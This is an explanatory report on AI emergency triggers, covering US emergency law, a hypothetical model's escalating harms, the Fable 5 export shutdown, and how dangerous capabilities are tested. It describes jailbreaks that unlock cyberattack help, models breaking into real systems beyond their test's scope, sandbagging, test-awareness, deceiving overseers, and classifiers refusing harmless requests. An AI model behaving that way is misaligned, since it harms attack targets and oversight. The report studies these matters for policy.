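# Capability evidence or actual harm: what should trigger a national AI emergency

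## What is a national AI emergency, and what could trigger one?

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that artificial intelligence is a national emergency and that Congress must act at once. His speech had no legal effect because, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the President can formally declare a national emergency under American law. No vote followed, and the bill Sanders wants has sat in a Senate committee since September. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people intellectually, and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

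Sanders based his case on expert warnings and recent disruptions. His prepared remarks, which Curi (2026) previewed in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of human extinction. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that he also pointed to outages that had disrupted banking, air travel and email a few weeks before, although the administration maintained that these were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He also compared AI companies with a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant whose food makes customers sick. In both comparisons the authorities act after someone has been harmed, whereas Sanders was asking Congress to act before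 the worst harm occurred.

Governments now have to decide whether to take emergency measures against a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time) when tests show that it could do grave harm, or to wait until it has done some.

### What a declaration does

In an emergency declaration, an authorised official formally states that an emergency exists and so gains extra legal powers. In many countries, the constitution lets a head of state suspend basic rights this way. The US President's emergency powers are more limited on paper. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) explains that they come mainly from Congress and do not override constitutional rights.

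The U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure. The President declares the emergency, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress, and publishes it. Before using any emergency power, the President must name the provisions of law that authorize it. The emergency ends after a year unless the President gives notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. The President can end it sooner by proclamation, and Congress can do so by joint resolution.

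Congress passed the Act because declared emergencies tended not to end. Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 was still in force in 1974, and so was the one Harry Truman proclaimed over Korea in 1950. The Act has worked poorly. It originally let a simple majority in each chamber cancel a declaration without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in 1983. Diamond (2026) notes in *One Emergency After Another* that Congress now needs two-thirds majorities to end an emergency the President wants to continue. Presidents have made 91 declarations under the Act, by the count in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026), and more than half remain in effect.

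The National Emergencies Act deliberately does not define an emergency. The Congressional Research Service, in *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), traced the omission to a Senate committee. The House bill would have required the President to find a declaration "essential" to defending the Constitution and to the nation's safety or well-being. The senators thought this wording was too broad and ambiguous, and feared that it might give the President a new power to declare emergencies, so they removed it and left any conditions to the individual statutes that grant the powers.

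That leaves the ordinary meaning of the word, which the Congressional Research Service pieced together from a dictionary as a sudden, unforeseen set of circumstances so dangerous to the nation that it requires prompt action to avert disaster. Both sides of the argument about AI can use this definition. Averting a disaster means acting before it happens, so an emergency can exist before anyone has been hurt. But "unforeseen" fits awkwardly with a danger that scientists have warned about for years and that companies test for before each release. The Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) adds the further difficulty of who perceives the emergency. Anyone can see a flood, but the first people to see a dangerous capability in an AI model will usually be employees of the company that built it.

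A declaration only unlocks powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. The Brennan Center for Justice's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018, updated periodically) lists 137 provisions that the President can activate alone and 13 more that need the approval of Congress, which is why both 137 and 150 appear in the press as totals. Goitein mentions some drastic ones, including powers to shut down or take over communications facilities, to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and to control domestic transport. Diamond counts nearly 100 that carry no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself, while others set their own conditions, such as a threat that comes substantially from abroad.

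An emergency declaration gives the President only the powers in those statutes. When Donald Trump suggested in 2025 that he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., Goitein observed that none of the 137 provisions gave him any authority over that force. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected his use of an emergency economic law to impose tariffs. A President who declared an AI emergency would likewise have to find a provision that gives him authority over a company's model.

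### An order against one model

When people talk about an AI emergency, they often mean something narrower than a declaration, such as an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to stop or restrict a model immediately. An order might require one developer to suspend access to one system for two weeks, without restricting the rest of the industry.

Such an order can follow an emergency declaration, but does not have to. Some American emergency laws work without one, including the Insurrection Act, which lets the President send troops to put down unrest. Agencies also take urgent measures under their everyday statutes, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* distinguishes these measures from the powers that a declaration makes available. Its examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted evictions and the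 workplace safety agency ordered vaccination. Both agencies claimed that they already had the power to do this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. An official who wants to stop a model quickly therefore needs a statute that authorizes it, whether or not the President has declared an emergency. Several members of Congress have introduced bills to provide a shutdown mechanism.

A mistaken two-week order against a single product would do far less harm than a mistaken declaration that opens up powers over transport and bank accounts and may still be in force decades later. The order could therefore reasonably require weaker evidence than the declaration. Public argument about "an AI emergency" often fails to distinguish between the two, and people who seem to disagree about evidence may have different measures in mind.

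### Where the idea of triggers came from

The present debate goes back to July 2024, when Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined in *AI Emergency Preparedness* how well the federal government could detect and respond to a fast-moving threat from AI. They borrowed their method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for events whose timing and exact form nobody knows. They worked through three scenarios: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

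In the first of these stories, the warning signs appear well before any damage. Tests show that the system is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and that it can find holes in the software meant to contain it. The company still uses the system internally because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline, resident auditors and emergency drills. They also suggested that preparedness plans might include "red-lines" or "triggers", set in advance, that specify when a response should begin.

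Setting triggers in advance would depart from how emergencies have usually been understood in American law. The Congressional Research Service leaves natural disasters out of its account of emergency powers, reasoning that the country has standing programmes for them and can deal with them by rule. Advance triggers would make the handling of AI emergencies somewhat more like that of hurricanes. The 2024 proposal did not settle which events should count, and that is now the main point of dispute.

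### One model, five possible triggers

An invented case helps to show the range. Suppose that an American company has built a frontier model called Heron.

In March the company's testers give Heron access to a replica of the control system of a city waterworks. Working alone, the model finds a previously unknown flaw, takes over the pumps and alters the chemical dosing. It succeeds in seven out of ten attempts. This is capability evidence, a term for test results, expert findings or intelligence showing that a model could cause or enable serious harm, whether or not it has. If the government had set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger measures are meant to begin, Heron might well have crossed it. Nobody has been hurt, and it is uncertain how closely the replica resembles a real waterworks. But the company holds the only copy of the model, so an order to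 delay the release would be completely effective.

Heron goes on sale in April with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. It refuses requests to help attack infrastructure, and the company monitors for people who try. Within a week, outside researchers find that Heron will comply if they describe the attack as a training exercise. The monitoring system flags none of their sessions. The model is no more capable than it was in March, but now any customer who discovers the trick can use the capability. The government can still have the company cut off access, but that will be more disruptive than a delay would have been, because businesses have started to depend on the product.

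In May somebody copies Heron's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and posts them online. Heron is now in effect an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, and users can remove its refusals. An order to the company does not affect these copies. Wasil and colleagues warned that a leak or theft of weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. In this example, officials can only warn the waterworks and help them repair the flaw.

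An intruder running one of the copies gets into a real waterworks in June and raises the dosing. An operator notices the reading and reverses the change within minutes. This is a near miss, in which safeguards or containment fail but little or no harm follows. It settles the doubt about the replica but does not show how often an operator would be watching.

In July the same attack succeeds at night in another town, and hundreds of people fall ill. Heron has now caused a serious incident, an event in which an AI system does substantial real harm. Investigators still have to establish that an attack took place, that the intruder used an AI model and that the model was Heron. The argument over the outages that Sanders cited suggests that this could take weeks and become political.

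These events could happen in a different order. If a company publishes a model's weights on purpose, the model spreads first, perhaps before anyone has found the dangerous capability. A model could also cause a disaster that no test had indicated. A government could require a combination of triggers, such as a dangerous capability and failed safeguards, which would have justified action against Heron in April but not in March. In the Heron case, though, officials knew more each month but could do less about it, and their ability to act fell most in May, before the first real attack.

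### The two positions

People who would act on capability evidence think March or April is the time to act. They fear harms that are very large and sometimes permanent, so emergency measures taken after preventable harm may do little good. They do not expect the evidence to become conclusive in time. Wasil and colleagues argued that full scientific agreement about the most extreme risks might not come until an emergency was dangerously close, and that a plausible threat to national security deserves preparation without certainty. A company that pauses a release can resume it later, but nobody can recall model weights once they have spread. Sanders also favors acting on capability evidence. In August 2026, The Daily Wire reported, he argued that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold". He was referring to OpenAI's promise to halt development at such a threshold until it had adequate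 safeguards.

People who would wait for harm worry about how presidents have used emergency powers. Goitein found that before 2019, the few declarations that did not involve foreign sanctions all answered sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. Trump then declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund, and in 2025 he declared nine emergencies in eight months. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), describe many of these powers as "near-blank checks". These critics are writing about tariffs, borders and energy, but their worry also applies to AI. Because the Act does not define an emergency, a President could base a declaration on a test result that few outsiders are able to check, and use it against a company he dislikes,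 whereas reporters, judges and voters could examine a poisoned town for themselves. A false alarm, meaning emergency measures against a threat that was not real or not serious, would also harm the people who rely on the model and make the next warning less credible. On this view, the government could still respond to Heron before July. It could spend the spring using its ordinary powers to inspect, warn and negotiate, and keep its emergency powers for an attack on a real waterworks.

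## What happened when the US restricted a model before any reported harm?

In June 2026 the US government faced a situation much like Heron's in April. A powerful new model was on sale, and researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Officials acted, and about a day after a cabinet member heard of the problem, Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, had withdrawn its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The President had not declared an emergency over the models, and nobody had reported any harm.

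### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks, and Anthropic wanted the firms to repair their own systems before hackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The paper cites Washington Post reporting that the episode damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the next models came out.

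Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

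Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him.

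The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

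### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a tool of export control law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. With an "is informed" letter, it instead tells a single company, in confidence, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that rulemaking involves. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one covering every foreigner in the world, as Lutnick's did. The China letters concerned specific buyers and often preceded a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related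 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used the second power before.

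Neither ground requires an emergency declaration, because Congress gave the department these powers for the routine regulation of trade. Emergency law might have served officials worse. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether they could have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court had refused to let Trump use for tariffs. The Act requires a declared emergency, and one already covered foreign threats to American communications technology. But that declaration was aimed at imports, and the Act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

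Officials did not have to publish any evidence either. The bureau sends these letters privately, and Congress has sharply limited court review of export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick warned in his letter that the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence services, but he did not say what those services could do with Fable 5 or why the risk justified a ban on Canadians.

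### Is answering a foreign user's prompt an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Much of the order's legality depended on whether this counts as an export, which is unsettled.

Export law covers some transfers in which nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick relied on this idea to apply the restriction to foreigners in the United States. But the rule requires a "release", and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in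 which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access within export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

The government could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets a rival copy the technology, giving access begins to look like releasing it. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares this with compiled software, which the deemed-export rule expressly leaves out even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The government could also use an argument Rozenshtein raised, that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to build tools for cyberattacks.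 This argument fits the Amazon finding better, but it does not fit the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help to produce.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and the published text supports his view. A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the problem. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

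### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called what the jailbreak unlocked a working cyber weapon. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official calling the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Officials also told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

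Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

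The two sides give different accounts of the launch. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it.

Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If Amazon's report was the only evidence the government had, these results badly weaken the case for singling out Fable 5.

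Anthropic's tests do not quite settle the argument, because Anthropic chose and ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. A commenter on *The Once and Future Fable 2*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objected that a weaker model may recognise a flaw when shown the right few lines, yet be unable to search a large program for flaws on its own. A safeguard that has failed once might also let other requests through. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only requests that are probably harmless and are blocked as a precaution, and none of the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Mowshowitz thought the US order was deeply foolish, but he accepted that outsiders could not rule out a real emergency until someone verified the technical claims.

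Officials also gave different reasons for the order, which implied different conditions for lifting it. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched, while the official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which no patch to Fable 5 would do.

### Was there any harm?

No official publicly identified an attack, a victim or a loss caused by either model. Kessler testified in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The closest report to one of actual harm was in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which cited a source who said that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White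 House knew. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak, and Mowshowitz suspected a mix-up with the earlier affair of the Korean company. Even if the officials' suspicion was correct, the incident would be a near miss, because it involved unauthorised access but no reported damage.

The harm people reported came from the shutdown. Legion, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the US and described its injury as "immediate, irreparable and existential" in a filing quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). More than 80 security and technology executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, arguing that he had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems, in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes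 Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

### What Anthropic gave in return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

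In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it detected, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

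The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed on 11 June, the two sides could have debated the technique's score. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work.

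Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Speed, breadth, proof and reversal

The case shows that a government can move quickly against a frontier model. The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter. That speed was possible because Anthropic held the only copies and complied immediately, and because the legal tool let officials skip every step at which someone might have asked for their evidence.

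The same tool made the order far too broad for the problem. Officials worried about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but they also cut off Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Temporarily suspending one public product would have matched the evidence better, but the bureau regulates exports and has no general power over unsafe software. The implied trigger was also broad. Anthropic warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases, because no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak.

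There is little public evidence on whether the order was justified, and most of it counts against the government. When members of Congress pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. But according to Anthropic, that body's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment explaining its alarm. The order looks like a false alarm, though an outsider cannot be certain without seeing what officials saw.

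The suspension itself was easy to reverse, since Anthropic could switch the models back on after 18 days, but its effect on the industry has lasted longer. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing scheme. Trump had set up that scheme on 2 June in an executive order that expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

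Nobody can say what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, because three days without reported harm prove little about its safety and the model was later patched. The government's motive is also hard to isolate. Months earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A government on good terms with the company might have settled the matter over the phone or ignored Amazon's warning.

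## How is a dangerous capability shown, and how reliable is the evidence?

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about what a demonstration proves. Amazon's finding and Anthropic's response could both be correct, but officials could not tell from either how likely an attack was.

A model causes serious harm only if four conditions hold. It must be capable of the harm. Someone must have access to that capability, either because the safeguards fail or because they have a copy without safeguards. That person must want to do damage and follow through, or the model must take the harmful step on its own. And the target's defences must be too weak to stop the attack. Testers know a good deal about the first condition and much less about the other three. Heron's March test on the replica waterworks, for instance, involved no attacker and no operator watching the dials.

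### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers usually start from a threat, such as an attack on a company's network, and break it into tasks with checkable answers. They run the model on each task many times and, where they can, compare its score with that of human experts. These tests are automated, so testers can easily repeat them for every new version. Many biology tests are multiple-choice questions. A common format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data.

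A low score may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. Specialists try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They give the model tools, reword the instructions, allow repeated attempts and switch off the safeguards, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. Testers can't easily tell when they have tried enough. Nguyen warns in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a powerful cyber tool inside an automated system connected to real infrastructure. A criminal group that has months to build such a system may get more out of a model than testers who have a week.

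METR, a research group that assesses AI risk, condenses a model's results on a set of mostly software tasks into one figure, the "time horizon". METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a law had set a capability threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. One of the measure's main creators had already cautioned, in a January post for METR (2026), that many people overstate its precision and that a time horizon is not the length of time for which an AI can work independently. An official in a hurry might well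 misread it that way.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 through a capture-the-flag challenge 43 times. The cyber safeguards were off, and the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

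The nine runs are evidence about the model's behavior more than its skill. They help show whether a model will take a harmful step that nobody asked for, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. But the rate comes from a single exercise in which the testers had set the model to break into a network with its safeguards removed, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary uses such as helping a customer with a spreadsheet.

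Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

This mistake made the tests more realistic than intended. The models got past real defences, so their success did not depend on an easy replica. The incidents are weaker evidence of what the models would knowingly do to real targets, because the instructions had said that the targets were not real. Anthropic at first relied heavily on that point. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence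 of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim.

Even counting the incidents was difficult. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, it came across an overlooked batch and found a fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. An official who asks a company whether its model has ever broken into a real system depends on a search like this, and might have received the wrong answer in July.

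### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks test a model without human users, so researchers also run controlled trials. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the model, and compare the results. They call the difference "uplift".

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and nearly all new to laboratory work. The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.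 The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did it about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the intermediate steps. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

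The trial was too small to rule out that the models gave novices meaningful help, because so few people finished in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, well over double the success rate.

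Someone who wants to wait for harm can point out that the models did much less than experts had feared. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish. Someone who wants to act early can reply that the trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times, and that the researchers say their result should not serve as a worst-case estimate. The volunteers were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain any materials.

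The time the study took is also a problem for emergency decisions. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, whereas officials dealt with Fable 5 in about a day.

Trials on computers are easier to organise. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience to do coding tasks. Such a trial can show whether a model helps beginners reach correct answers, but it doesn't test whether they can do laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

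Developers also run their own trials. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints that the company keeps strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The blocked attempts may be the more important evidence for an emergency, since they suggest that some people have the motive. To rely on either, a government would need the trial data and the details of the attempts, not just Amodei's description of them.

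### Testing the safeguards

Specialists test safeguards by assuming the model has the dangerous ability and trying to get past the safeguards to reach it. They attempt jailbreaks and record how many harmful requests get through, how much effort that takes and how many harmless requests the safeguards block by mistake. The results cover only the techniques they tried. For example, Anthropic's 99% figure for its new Fable 5 classifier applied to a method that everyone involved already knew about.

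Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers its models posed between February and July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and judged in retrospect that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought. Any official who assessed that risk during those months would have counted on a protection that was partly missing.

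The table sets the main kinds of test against the four conditions for harm.

| Kind of test | Ability | Access | Someone, or a model, that acts | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Yes | No | No | Only in simulation |
| Expert elicitation | Yes, closer to the maximum | No | No | Only in simulation |
| Controlled trial with people | Yes, in ordinary hands | No | Effort and skill, but not intent | No |
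| Test of safeguards | No | Yes, for the techniques tried | No | No |
| Test of the model's conduct | Partly | No | Yes, for a model acting alone | Rarely, and mostly by accident |

The last column is nearly empty because these are all tests of models, and finding out how a real waterworks would cope requires inspecting it.

### Errors in both directions

Success in a test is stronger evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a well-built replica of a network, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the reason may be a lack of ability, poor instructions, missing tools or the model's own behaviour.

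Models can often tell when they are being tested. This matters most for tests of conduct, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They can look for it by comparing a model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills, though they could miss sandbagging that is subtle and consistent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that they might recognise tests more often, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training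 has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on the safety benchmarks. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model gets nearly every task right, its score shows only that it is at least that good. According to the blog commentary on Anthropic's report, this had happened to the company's best tests of automated research, leaving the company less sure of its "low" rating. Such a score no longer provides reassurance, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous.

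Exaggeration mostly comes later, when people use a model's test results to predict what will happen outside the test. Leading models had outscored experts on biology benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues found that novices struggled to turn the same models' advice into laboratory results. A replica network used in a test may have no staff to notice an intruder. A tester may show officials the one impressive attempt and leave out the failures. A demonstration with no comparison can make an ordinary ability look new, which was Anthropic's main complaint about the Amazon finding.

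A government can therefore put a fair amount of trust in a careful finding that a model can do something. It should put much less trust in a finding that a model cannot do something, and be most suspicious of a prediction of harm based on a capability test alone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies run many of these tests on their own models, so the reliability of the evidence depends largely on whether outsiders can check the conclusions. METR has tried to check them several times in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support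 that claim.

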